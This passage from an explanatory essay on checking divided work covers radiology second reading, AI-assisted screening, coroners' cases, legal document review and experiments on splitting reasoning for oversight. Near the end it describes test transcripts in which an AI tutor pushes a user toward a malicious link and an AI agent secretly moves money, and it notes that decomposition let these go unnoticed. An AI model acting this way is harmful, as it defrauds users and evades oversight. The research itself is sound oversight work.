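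Deference also depends on who the other reader is. At a Scottish screening centre, the second reader starts blind but can choose to reveal the first reader's name and opinion. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 examinations there and found that second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. Pairs who agreed more often didn't find noticeably fewer cancers, but the study had no data on cancers that appeared between screenings, which would have shown what both readers had missed. The arbiter also sees both earlier opinions, so the final decision isn't independent.

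### AI as one of the readers

In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists screened 105,934 women with or without help from AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, the software marked suspicious areas on the images and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

Early results showed that radiologists did 44% less reading work for the AI group and found 29% more cancers, Lund University reports. These results did not show whether radiologists were missing more dangerous cancers. The follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening or within two years.

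| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly judged to be cancer-free. The higher sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the lower rate of interval cancers was not. The data were consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which was within the limit of 20% more that the researchers had set in advance.

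The trial is good evidence that a second human reading is more valuable for some scans than for others. It doesn't show whether the improvement came from choosing which scans got two readers or from marking suspicious areas, because the AI group had both. AJMC notes that the trial was also limited to one country and one round of screening, and that the results might have been different with less experienced radiologists.

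Even a system that helps on average can mislead radiologists when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were always right for the first 10 images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

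Those figures show how strongly radiologists can defer to suggestions, but they don't predict how often this happens in a hospital. The researchers made up the suggestions, and a real product might be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. Radiologists might then have fewer chances to be misled, although a long run of correct answers might make them less watchful.

The effect was much smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those changes held elsewhere, AI feedback would improve accuracy overall as long as the AI was right more than about 26% of the time (4.8 divided by 18.2). For students, whose accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the threshold is about 42%. Participants gave their own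 answer before seeing the AI feedback, which may have made them less willing to abandon it.

People can also defer to AI at a later step. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, trainee radiologists classified breast images and then recommended what to do for the patient. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed their recommendation to follow a wrong AI estimate. Checking only the classifications would have missed these mistakes.

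### Checking a sample

In peer review, radiologists usually reread a small share of their colleagues' reports. Suppose 300 of a hospital's 10,000 reports contain a major error, and someone rereads a random 5%. Those 500 reports will contain, on average, 15 of the errors, so even a perfect checker would leave the other 285 uncorrected. If checkers catch only two-thirds of the errors they see, as the consultants in the British audit did, they will find about 10, and the hospital will estimate its error rate at 2% when it is really 3%.

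A perfect checker finds about three errors for every 100 reports reread, whether the hospital reviews every report or a random sample. Sampling lets the hospital estimate its error rate and compare it between years or kinds of scan, but it corrects errors only in the few reports sampled.

The estimate can be rough too. A perfect checker's count in this example would usually fall between 8 and 22, giving a measured rate of 1.6% to 4.4%. Smaller audits are less reliable. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Is That Your Final Answer?*, a template for auditing trainees' night reports, suggests comparing perhaps 50 or 100 provisional reports with the final ones, with a target of 5% for major discrepancies. If the true rate of major discrepancies were 10%, a 50-report audit would still meet the target about 11% of the time.

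The table shows each protocol's results per 10,000 scans. The studies had different patients and counted different kinds of error, so the table is a guide to each protocol's benefits and drawbacks, not a ranking.

| Protocol | What it catches | What it introduces | Human work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant rereads a report they can see | 510 major errors | 40 major errors | 10,000 more readings | Howlett and colleagues |
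| Blind second reader, every disagreement recalled | 8 more cancers than one reader | 54 more needless recalls | 10,000 more readings | Coolen and colleagues |
| Blind instead of open second reading, with arbitration | No clear change in cancers found | 22 fewer needless recalls | 20 more disagreements to arbitrate | Cooper and colleagues |
| AI scoring and marking instead of two readers for every scan | A larger share of cancers | No clear change in needless recalls | About 8,800 fewer readings | Gommers and colleagues; Lund University |
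| Random 5% sample by a perfect checker | 15 of 300 major errors | None | 500 more readings | The example above |

The death of Matthew Goldsmith shows why hospitals need peer review and how little it can do for an individual patient. He died at Queen's Hospital in Romford, east London, in October 2024, aged 44, after an artery that supplies the bowel became blocked. The coroner found that three radiologists had failed to report abnormal arteries on three CT scans since January 2020 (Persaud, 2025, *Matthew Goldsmith*). The April 2024 scan showed severe narrowing of the artery that later became blocked, but the radiologist reported no significant abnormality. Persaud concluded that identifying the narrowing then would have prevented his death.

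Persaud wrote that the Royal College of Radiologists requires peer review of 5–10% of reports, and that the hospital trust had no such system at the time of the inquest. In its reply, Barking, Havering and Redbridge University Hospitals NHS Trust's *Regulation 28 Report on the death of Mr Matthew Goldsmith* (2025), the trust said it already reviewed 5% of ordinary X-rays and promised to review 3% of radiology cases each month, rising to 5% from June 2026. Everlight, the outside company that reads the trust's scans at night, already reviewed 2–10% of its own reports, and the trust said it would model its new process on Everlight's. In this case, the outsourced service had a broader routine check than the hospital that hired it.

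A random 5% sample would have had a one-in-20 chance of including Goldsmith's April scan, and about a 14% chance of including at least one of the three scans. Peer review might still have shown that the department's radiologists often overlooked arteries, if they did. The trust already held meetings to discuss discrepancies, but such meetings can only cover errors that somebody has noticed.

### Checking what the lawyers left out

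Legal review uses both full rereading and sampling, but mostly on different documents. In second-level review, a more senior reviewer or a lawyer at the firm rereads documents that a first-level reviewer has tagged. Barnett and Godjevac explain that documents marked responsive are usually reread because someone has to check them for privilege and for passages that need redacting. Reviewers therefore tend to catch documents wrongly marked responsive, but they usually miss relevant documents that were wrongly discarded unless the team rereads or samples the discards.

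Law firms have a practical reason for this imbalance. Handing over a privileged document can do immediate damage, while the other side may never learn about a responsive document it didn't receive. If it does find out, a court may penalise the client for withholding evidence.

Legal checkers, like radiologists, are influenced by decisions they can see. Barnett and Godjevac quote a warning from a study of medical coding that reviewers are more likely to approve someone's choice than to make it independently. A low correction rate in second-level review may therefore partly reflect the checkers' willingness to agree. The seven groups in Barnett and Godjevac's own study disagreed widely even though each had run its usual quality checks. Checks within a team can make its members more consistent with each other without bringing them closer to what the client's lawyer wants.

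Many teams check discarded documents by searching for words they already associate with the case, which Barnett and Godjevac call judgmental sampling. In the lawsuit over the faulty pump, a manager might search the discards for "pump", "seal" and "failure". That would miss a document in which an engineer wrote that "the blue ones are weeping again". The manager also can't use the search results to estimate how many relevant documents remain, because the results aren't a random sample.

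An elusion test avoids that problem by drawing documents at random from everything the team has discarded. Suppose a team discards 100,000 documents and a checker reads 1,500 of them without finding a relevant one. If a proportion p of the discards is relevant, the chance of this is about (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.2%, which is the 95% upper bound on p. So the result is consistent with as many as 200 relevant documents in the discards. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same bound.

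Whether 200 missed documents would be a good result depends on how many relevant documents the team found. With at most 200 missed, a team that found 5,000 would have a recall of at least 96%, but if it found only 100, recall could be as low as 33%. The size of the collection also matters, because the same clean sample from 10 million discards would give the same 0.2% bound but allow for up to 20,000 missed documents.

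The calculation assumes that the person checking the sample recognises every relevant document in it. If the checker recognises only a fraction r of them, the bound rises to 0.2% divided by r. In the 2009 TREC exercise, the review-company lawyers recognised about 25% of the documents relevant to the request for financial forecasts. At that rate, a clean sample would be consistent with nearly 800 missed documents instead of 200.

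Even that may be too optimistic. A reviewer has already failed to recognise each relevant document in the discards, so a checker with the same training and instructions may well miss it too. A checker who knows that a colleague has rejected every document in the sample may also read less carefully. The firm could test its checker by mixing in some documents that the lead lawyer has already judged relevant, without saying which. These should include difficult documents that earlier reviewers missed, because a checker who spots the obvious ones may still overlook the kind that reviewers tend to discard.

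## What goes wrong between the parts, and who answers for the whole?

A radiologist can correct a mistake within a day and the patient can still go untreated, because nobody tells the doctors in charge. A scan can also go to a competent radiologist who has no experience with that kind of patient. Neither failure shows up clearly in anyone's error rate. Professional rules mostly make one person or firm answer for the whole job, but are much less specific about what they have to check.

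### A correction that nobody passed on

Khadija Kerri went into Doncaster Royal Infirmary on 19 June 2024 with a head wound and other injuries after falling downstairs at home. Everlight Radiology read her CT scans remotely the same day and missed two fractures in her neck and one in a rib. According to the coroner's report, *Khadija Kerri* (Slater, 2025), Everlight's routine peer review found the mistake the following day. The company put an addendum on the system it shared with the hospital, and somebody phoned the emergency department that evening. The doctors treating Kerri did not act on the news until 23 June, after which staff immobilised the fractures.

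Everlight's second reading caught the mistake, and a study comparing provisional reports with later ones would record a serious error corrected within about a day. Slater attributed the further delay to the hospital, which had no clear procedure for getting an addendum to the team treating the patient.

Kerri died in hospital on 3 July. The inquest concluded that she died primarily of heart disease, with an acute coronary event as the medical cause, and listed background conditions including the fall, multiple fractures, dementia and diabetes. Slater found that the missing procedure delayed appropriate care, but did not find that the delay caused her death.

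In reply, Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals (2025) described a new protocol for critical findings outside working hours. The remote radiologist will phone the person who requested the scan and record the conversation in the report. That is better than calling a department, but it may not be enough for a correction that arrives a day later, when that person may have gone home. The trust also stressed that the protocol doesn't replace the requester's duty to read reports and act on them. But a doctor who has already read a report has little reason to open it again. The trust itself overlooked the coroner's first notice and replied about a month after the original deadline.

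A report can go unread even when it contains no correction. Jordanne Roberts went to the Alexandra Hospital in Redditch in August 2024, also after a fall downstairs, and had a CT scan that the hospital reported in two parts. The first part didn't mention a blood clot in her lungs (a pulmonary embolism) but made clear that a final report would follow. The final report identified the clot. By then a locum (temporary) doctor who didn't know about the two-part system had sent her home. She died two days after the scan.

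In *Jordanne Roberts*, Reid (2025) concluded that neglect contributed to the death, and that identifying and treating the clot in hospital would probably have prevented it. The coroner's report doesn't identify who read the scan, but the radiologist's accuracy wasn't the problem. The hospital trained its own doctors to read both parts and told new locums to do so in an induction pack. It also invited existing locums to training sessions but kept no record of who came. The trust apologised and said it had made changes (BBC News, *Patient died after locum missed extra scan report*).

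### Corrections that come too late

Emergency patients can't always wait for a second reading. In the British audit of abdominal scans, 98.3% of patients had a provisional report available before surgery. Of the 554 patients whose report had an addendum, only 356 (64.3%) had the addendum available in time.

Howlett and colleagues also looked at whether corrections arrived before surgery. Among surgical patients with an addendum, 60 had a major discrepancy in their provisional report. The second reader corrected 45 of these reports, but 14 of the corrections weren't available until after the operation, so only 31 of the 60 patients (52%) had a corrected report in time.

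The auditors judged that one of those 14 patients was harmed. Some of the others may have needed the same operation anyway, or the surgeon may have found the real problem during it. The low figure could also be due to chance. Of the 132 surgical patients whose provisional report had a major discrepancy, the auditors judged that 36 were harmed, usually because surgery was delayed.

Even the 52% may overstate how often surgeons had read the report before operating. The auditors checked only whether it was in the patient's notes or on the computer system before surgery. By that measure, Kerri's addendum was available on 20 June.

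Some mistakes take much longer to find. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Janet Seddon*, the coroner describes a CT scan first reported on 30 January 2023. The hospital trust learned on 7 February that the report had missed an abdominal problem needing urgent assessment. Seddon's bowel obstruction had progressed significantly, and she died on 9 February after an operation.

### The wrong reader for the scan

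Raisa Iordan was 19 months old when her family brought her back to Dewsbury District Hospital on the evening of 12 November 2023. She had been there that afternoon with a suspected viral illness, and was now having seizures. The hospital sent her brain scan to Telemedicine Clinic, a company that had covered the trust's out-of-hours radiology since 2021.

According to the coroner's report in *Raisa Iordan* (Keighley, 2026), the company had radiologists in several specialties, but their expertise was in adults. A general radiologist with no experience in paediatric radiology read the scan and reported no convincing evidence of an acute problem inside the skull. Reviewers at Sheffield Children's Hospital later found obvious herniation, meaning that swelling had pushed parts of the brain downwards.

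The radiographer who took the scan had already thought it looked abnormal, and phoned the company to ask whether it needed more images. The conversation covered possible raised pressure in the skull, but Keighley doesn't say whether the radiologist who wrote the report knew about the call. Other things besides distance can block a warning. In Dewsbury, a more senior doctor who believed a fever was causing the seizures had ignored a junior doctor's concerns about Raisa's symptoms.

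Raisa died on 30 November. The inquest concluded that she died of natural causes, but that staff in Dewsbury had missed opportunities to escalate her care. Keighley called her illness exceedingly rare and rapid, and noted that the treating team knew she needed a specialist unit whatever the scan showed. The coroner's report doesn't attribute her death to the misread scan. Telemedicine Clinic's *Response to Regulation 28 Report* (2026) says that the coroner concluded the outcome would not have been different, but the published report contains no such finding.

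Telemedicine Clinic's ordinary quality checks could easily miss a weakness in reading children's scans. The company estimates that children make up 1–2% of its British emergency work. Reviewers check at least 5% of its radiologists' reports, according to *Response from Mid Yorkshire Teaching Hospital NHS Trust* (2026). If they checked a random 5% of 10,000 emergency reports, only five to ten of those 500 would concern children. Even if the radiologists misread one child's scan in five, the reviewers would see only one or two of those mistakes, which would hardly affect the overall error rate.

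Telemedicine Clinic now flags children's scans as high-risk and puts a senior radiologist on every emergency shift to give second opinions. It aims to have a senior consultant reread every child's CT scan within the same shift, and it offers hospitals a second reading in advance for children up to five. Mid Yorkshire Teaching NHS Trust replied to the coroner on the same day and didn't mention taking up that offer. It reminded its doctors to consider the patient's whole condition and not to rely solely on imaging reports. That is sensible advice, but doctors order a scan because they can't see inside the patient, so they often can't tell when the report is wrong.

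It isn't clear that a hospital radiologist would have done better. Telemedicine Clinic points out that general radiologists commonly read children's emergency scans across the British health service, and the trust acknowledges that nobody in West Yorkshire routinely offers specialist readings of children's scans overnight. Outsourcing may have hidden the lack of a specialist without causing it.

### A finding left out on purpose

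In another case involving Everlight and the Doncaster hospital, the radiologist had apparently followed instructions. Dame Julie Kenny went into hospital with abdominal pain in February 2025. Her CT scan showed early signs of a twisted intestine, including a swirl in the mesentery, the tissue that carries blood vessels to the bowel. The Everlight radiologist didn't report the swirl. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Inquest finds teleradiologist missed twisted intestine on CT scan*, the radiologist told the inquest that clinicians had said not to mention swirling for every patient because it was often insignificant.

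A second scan a week later led to emergency surgery the same day, but Kenny died the following week. Davis-Smith's *Inquest finds there were 'missed opportunities'* reports that the coroner concluded she would likely have survived if doctors had known the "full picture" after the first scan.

The instruction made some sense, since doctors who get a warning about every harmless swirl may start to ignore the warnings. But it relied on the radiologist to recognise when a swirl mattered, which can depend on symptoms the doctors know more about. The doctors couldn't tell from the report that the radiologist had left anything out. The instruction may explain only part of the failure, because a consultant who later reviewed the scan also saw blocked blood vessels, a sign that the bowel was starting to die.

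### J-M Manufacturing v. McDermott

The best-known legal dispute about supervising outsourced reviewers is J-M Manufacturing's malpractice suit against the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. J-M had hired McDermott to defend it against whistleblowers, who were suing on the government's behalf over the quality of plastic pipes J-M had sold to public bodies. J-M later replaced the firm, then sued it in June 2011. *Amid rising fears of e-discovery malpractice, huge law firm faces client lawsuit* (Hilson, 2011) reports that the suit was believed to be the first malpractice case over a failure to supervise contract lawyers.

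J-M's complaint describes a long chain of handoffs. About 160 people held files likely to be responsive. Two outside companies, Navigant and Stratify, ran the files through software filters meant to separate privileged and non-responsive documents from the rest. The government returned the first production after finding many privileged documents in it. For the second production, contract lawyers from Hudson Legal sorted the documents flagged as potentially privileged, according to eDiscovery Daily's *Third Party Vendors Named in McDermott eDiscovery Malpractice Case*.

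The second production contained about 250,000 documents. According to J-M, roughly 3,900 of them (1.6%) were privileged, and the government passed those on to the whistleblowers' lawyers. J-M alleged that McDermott's own lawyers had done only "limited spot-checking" of the contract lawyers' decisions and no further privilege review.

McDermott denied the claims, and a spokesperson said that J-M itself had retained the contract lawyers (ABA Journal, *Malpractice Suit Targets Quality of BigLaw's Temporary Lawyers*). So the two sides disagreed about both who had hired the reviewers and how well McDermott had supervised them.

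Better spot-checks might not have solved the problem. According to *Five ways to avoid getting sued for discovery malpractice*, which Hilson later wrote for the review-software company Logikcull, a vendor forgot to run 180,000 records through the privilege filter. The contract lawyers were supposed to review documents the filter had picked out, so they would never have seen any privileged documents among those records. McDermott could have reread every decision they made and still missed those documents.

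A similar mistake happened in 2011, after McDermott had left the case and another law firm was representing J-M. Stratify released about 9,650 files without first giving them to the lawyers for review. About 500 were allegedly privileged, according to eDiscovery Daily's *J-M Manufacturing Tries to Clawback Privileged Documents*. A judge in the whistleblower case said that "this is an error twice, three times, four times". The later mistake doesn't clear McDermott, but it suggests that the handoff from vendor to lawyers was a weak point whichever firm was in charge.

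The whistleblowers' lawyers refused to return the documents from the second production. They argued that J-M had given up its right to withhold them, because McDermott had conducted two privilege reviews and J-M had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure. Logikcull recommends asking the court in advance for an order under which disclosing a document doesn't waive privilege. Such an order makes mistakes easier to undo, though it doesn't prevent them.

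McDermott moved the malpractice suit to federal court, and J-M asked to have it sent back to state court. None of these accounts reports a verdict or settlement, so J-M's claims about poor supervision remain allegations.

### Who is responsible under the rules

Law Journal Newsletters (2011) concluded from the J-M case that a law firm can delegate tasks but not overall responsibility. The American Bar Association had already taken that position in Formal Opinion 08-451 (2008), which allows a firm to outsource work to lawyers or non-lawyers, including people abroad, as long as the firm remains ultimately responsible for competent service. The firm should look into the provider's background and security, supervise the work and charge a reasonable fee. In a typical outsourcing arrangement, the client must also agree before the firm shares confidential information. The opinion is advisory, and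 each state sets its own binding rules.

What counts as appropriate supervision is less clear. At the time of the J-M suit, legal ethics professor Stephen Gillers said the standards for supervising vendors were still imprecise, as Above the Law reported. The Bar Association's opinion doesn't specify how many of a contract reviewer's decisions a lawyer should reread, so a firm may not learn that it checked too few until a client sues.

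German law is stricter about remote radiology, allowing it only as an exception to fill gaps in care. Storjohann and colleagues describe strict requirements for the radiologist's experience and qualifications, in addition to the limits on hours and distance that applied in Greifswald. Hospitals need special approval for round-the-clock remote reading. These rules make it harder to send a scan to a distant or unqualified reader, but they would not by themselves have helped Kerri, whose doctors needed to hear about a correction the radiologists had already made.

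Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities, uses payment rules instead. With narrow exceptions, it can't pay for services provided outside the United States, and its guidance applies this to a radiologist in India who reads an American patient's scan. A doctor abroad can still write a preliminary report for the hospital, but Medicare will pay only for a reading done in the United States. This gives hospitals that use readers abroad a financial reason to get a second reading at home, but it doesn't ensure that the second radiologist looks carefully.

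In Britain, several parties share responsibility. The doctor who requests a scan must read the radiologist's report, the hospital chooses the company, and the company checks its own radiologists. After a death, a coroner can send a warning report to anyone with the power to prevent another death. Slater addressed the Kerri warning to the hospital trust and sent Everlight a copy. Keighley addressed the Iordan warning to both the trust and Telemedicine Clinic.

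### Does a signature mean that somebody looked?

A signature on a report doesn't guarantee that the signer checked the work. Rajashakher Reddy, a radiologist in Atlanta, ran a company that read scans for hospitals. Federal prosecutors showed that thousands of its reports had gone out under a radiologist's signature although no radiologist had looked at the images. Assistants who weren't doctors had drafted them. A jury convicted Reddy of fraud in 2011, and a judge later sentenced him to four and a half years in prison. Many of the drafts may well have been accurate, but the hospitals were paying for a doctor's reading and didn't get one.

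Deliberate fraud on this scale is probably much rarer than hurried review. A local group may keep only a small part of the fee for rereading a scan, which can encourage haste. A hurried review can also look reassuring, because a radiologist who hardly looks will change few reports. Computer logs can show that someone signed a report without opening the images, but not how carefully they looked.

In a large lawsuit, the lawyer who answers for a production can't read all of it. At one document a minute for eight hours a day, J-M's 250,000 documents would take one person about 520 working days. But the lawyer could read a random sample of 500 in about a day. If 1.6% of the documents were privileged, the sample would contain about eight privileged ones on average, and there would be less than a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contained none. A lawyer who recognised even one or two of them could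 stop the production before it was sent.

The sample has to come from the final set of documents, because a sample of the contract reviewers' decisions would miss any document that skipped their review. Radiology has no comparable point at which all the work can be held. Each report goes out separately, often within an hour, and a doctor may act on it before anyone can check a sample.

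## What happened when researchers split reasoning into pieces on purpose?

Splitting a judgment into pieces has helped people in some experiments and misled them in others. It tended to help when a person could look up each piece, or when the person working on a piece could still see the whole problem. It did badly when the evidence was scattered across a text, or when none of the pieces covered the main question. Most of the experiments are small, and none gives strong evidence that people who each see only a fragment can judge work they couldn't judge as a whole.

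### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought ran the most direct test of its own hypothesis in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), which asked people to judge claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews without reading the reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then built a case for the claim as a claim tree, in which several subclaims supported the main claim and short quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

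Each judge saw only one step. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with its quotations. A claim passed only if every step in its tree passed.

The main analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Judges who saw only the claim were guessing, with a median estimate of 50% for both true and false claims. Using the full trees gave better results. At least four people judged each step, and the size of the improvement depended on which of their estimates Ought counted and how high that estimate had to be.

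| Estimate that counted at each step | Had to exceed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the lowest (1st percentile) | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Almost the lowest (1st percentile) | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Ought picked the first row after seeing the results because it identified the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. The same kind of tuning lifted accuracy on the bare claims to 0.55, even though those judges were guessing, so part of the 0.69 probably comes from tuning too. Calling every claim false would have scored 0.51.

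The precision in the first row came about because a single very sceptical judgment could get a tree rejected, and each tree received about 32 judgments on average. Only 11 of the 49 claims passed, and ten of those were true. Judges disagreed about the same step as widely as legal reviewers disagree about the same email, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims.

One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". A judge who saw only those lines would reasonably picture teenagers. Ebert meant immature adults, and his review makes this fairly clear, for example by mentioning that one of them is a college graduate. But the clues were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the second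 expert had to rebut the claim with quotations of about 200 characters.

Judges passed more false claims because of missing evidence than because of misleading evidence. Ought lists nine false claims that passed at the 25th-percentile setting, although the rates in the table imply eight. In eight of the nine, judges didn't notice that evidence the claim needed was missing. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that Ebert was glad it was spreading. None established that its politics were the reason, which was in fact its artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out this gap, because no quotation from a review can show that something is missing.

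The same setting rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of those rejections. In six, the evidence was too indirect to fit into a small tree. For example, a critic can describe a film warmly for two paragraphs without ever stating that it is good.

Ought expected larger trees to help, but the results don't show whether trees with subclaims did better than trees with quotations alone, which had a tuned accuracy of 0.65. A single person could also have done the task by reading a page or two. That made it possible to score the judges, but the experiment provides little evidence about problems too big for one reader.

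### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought had also helped with an earlier experiment, in which people solved programming problems in relay. The problems came from Project Euler, a website that sets mathematical puzzles and checks the answers automatically. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen them, until somebody got the answer. Players had to make sense of the earlier work within their own ten minutes.

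Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. The organisers thought one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours would have been enough for 32 problems.

The comparison is rough, since nobody ran a group of solo programmers alongside the relay. The players were also new to this way of working, and only 25 of the problems got more than five turns. But some of the failures are informative. In the longest relay, which passed through 41 people, a mistake in a single line of code survived to the end because ten minutes wasn't long enough to find it in such a large program.

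One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes with no obvious next step. Turns went better when the previous player had left a small, well-defined job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. A newcomer could do that without understanding the rest of the problem. But whoever defined the job had to understand the problem well enough to define it, and also had only ten minutes.

### Summarising a book from its parts

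Splitting a task worked well enough to train an AI system when there was an obvious way to divide it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, which could then read only about 1,500 words at once, to summarise whole novels. A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left. For context, the model also saw as many of the preceding summaries as would fit.

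People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing the better of two. They didn't need to read the book, because they compared each summary only with the text the model had been given. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgment.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular new books and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, scores that human summaries sometimes got. But on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events. They also scored lower than the model's work on any single step, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary.

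Some of those mistakes came from lost context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks a character for their hand in a dance. The model was given only that passage, and its summary described a marriage proposal. A person checking the summary against the same passage might well have approved it. At higher levels, raters compared summaries only with lower-level summaries, so they could not catch false statements carried over from those. Wu and colleagues thought letting raters consult the original text might have helped, but decided against it because of the model's short context window and the added complexity.

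Better access to the text wouldn't solve every problem. A detail in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter. A major theme, such as resentment between two characters, may build up through dozens of small moments, none of them important enough to include in a chapter summary.

Newer models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need this method to summarize it. The supervision problem remains, because a person who hasn't read the book can't easily tell whether the summary is right.

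### Splitting code so that people can repair it

The most encouraging result comes from an experiment in which every participant could see the whole program. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 30 programmers faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for difficult competition problems. Eleven of the programmers were experts, including several olympiad medallists. They sometimes got the original program and sometimes a version that GPT-4 had rearranged into smaller functions, each with a description of its job. The rearranged version behaved the same way as the original and had the same mistakes.

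| | Fully repaired, original program | Fully repaired, split program | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% | 3.3 times |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% | 2.4 times |

There were only 30 test problems, so each of these gains amounts to ten more programs. Both were statistically significant. In one case, the split version put two special cases into separate functions, and people quickly noticed that a third was missing. Ought's judges overlooked this kind of gap, but these programmers could see the full problem and run their own tests.

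The way GPT-4 split the program also mattered. Wen and colleagues first timed people as they repaired programs that had been split in different ways, and asked what helped. GPT-4 then used those records to criticise, revise and rank its own attempts at splitting. This helped more than turning every loop and condition into its own function, or asking GPT-4 to split the program with only a few generic examples.

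People were poor at predicting which splits would help. When shown two versions of a program, they picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, picked it 62.5% of the time after seeing examples from the repair sessions. So a split that looks sensible to the person making it may not help the person using it.

### When the main question disappears

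The newest human trial covers a much wider range of tasks, and its results are worse. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on which the model GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model broke each question into subtasks, about nine on average, and answered them all. A person also had to answer any subtask on which the model's confidence was below 80%. The person could see the whole question and correct the other subtasks. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

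On 122 hard questions, people working this way were right 26.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people working unaided and 37.7% for the model alone. The table gives the number of questions each method got right by majority vote, calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of question | Questions | People unaided | Split between model and people | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up linked facts | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
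| Understanding a long story | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Spotting a deceptive AI | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

The whole deficit comes from the last kind of question. On the other 105 questions, the split method got 36 right, unaided people got 34, and the model got 32. Those totals are too close to show that splitting helped, but they don't suggest it did much harm overall.

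The deception questions were about whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, an AI tutor talks about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the question into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an AI agent secretly moves money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, none of them about whether the agent was doing anything wrong. It answered all 14 with high confidence and required no human input.

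The radiologists had a similar problem when they didn't mention the neck arteries until somebody asked about them. But the subtasks came from one model following one set of instructions, and Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's behaviour. That could well fix these 17 cases. Other questions left out in the same way would be harder to guard against, because the model's confidence in the subtasks gave no sign that anything was missing.

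The split suited questions that chained several facts together, since a person could search for each fact separately, and people had to answer nearly half of the subtasks for those questions. On the long stories, they had to answer only 0.5% of the subtasks. Xu and colleagues credit the split with focusing people's attention, but its score on the stories matched the model's own, so most of the gain over unaided people there may have come from the model.

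Science questions went wrong for a different reason. Many required people to weigh several technical constraints together, and the participants weren't experts. On some questions the model answered every subtask confidently but made a mistake along the way and based its final answer on it. The unaided score may also be slightly too high, because the correct option always came first. On the logic puzzles, the model sometimes translated each statement into formal notation but never included a subtask for solving the puzzle.

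*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a later 2026 paper, still treats it as an open question which tasks people can usefully split. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some subtasks will remain so hard that experts disagree about them, but that splitting is still worthwhile if each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole. But the gardening subtasks were very easy to judge, so a split also has to keep the subtasks relevant to the original question.

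### Experts who can only rule answers out

Another approach leaves the task whole and asks specialists to judge it from their own fields. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from answers like that.

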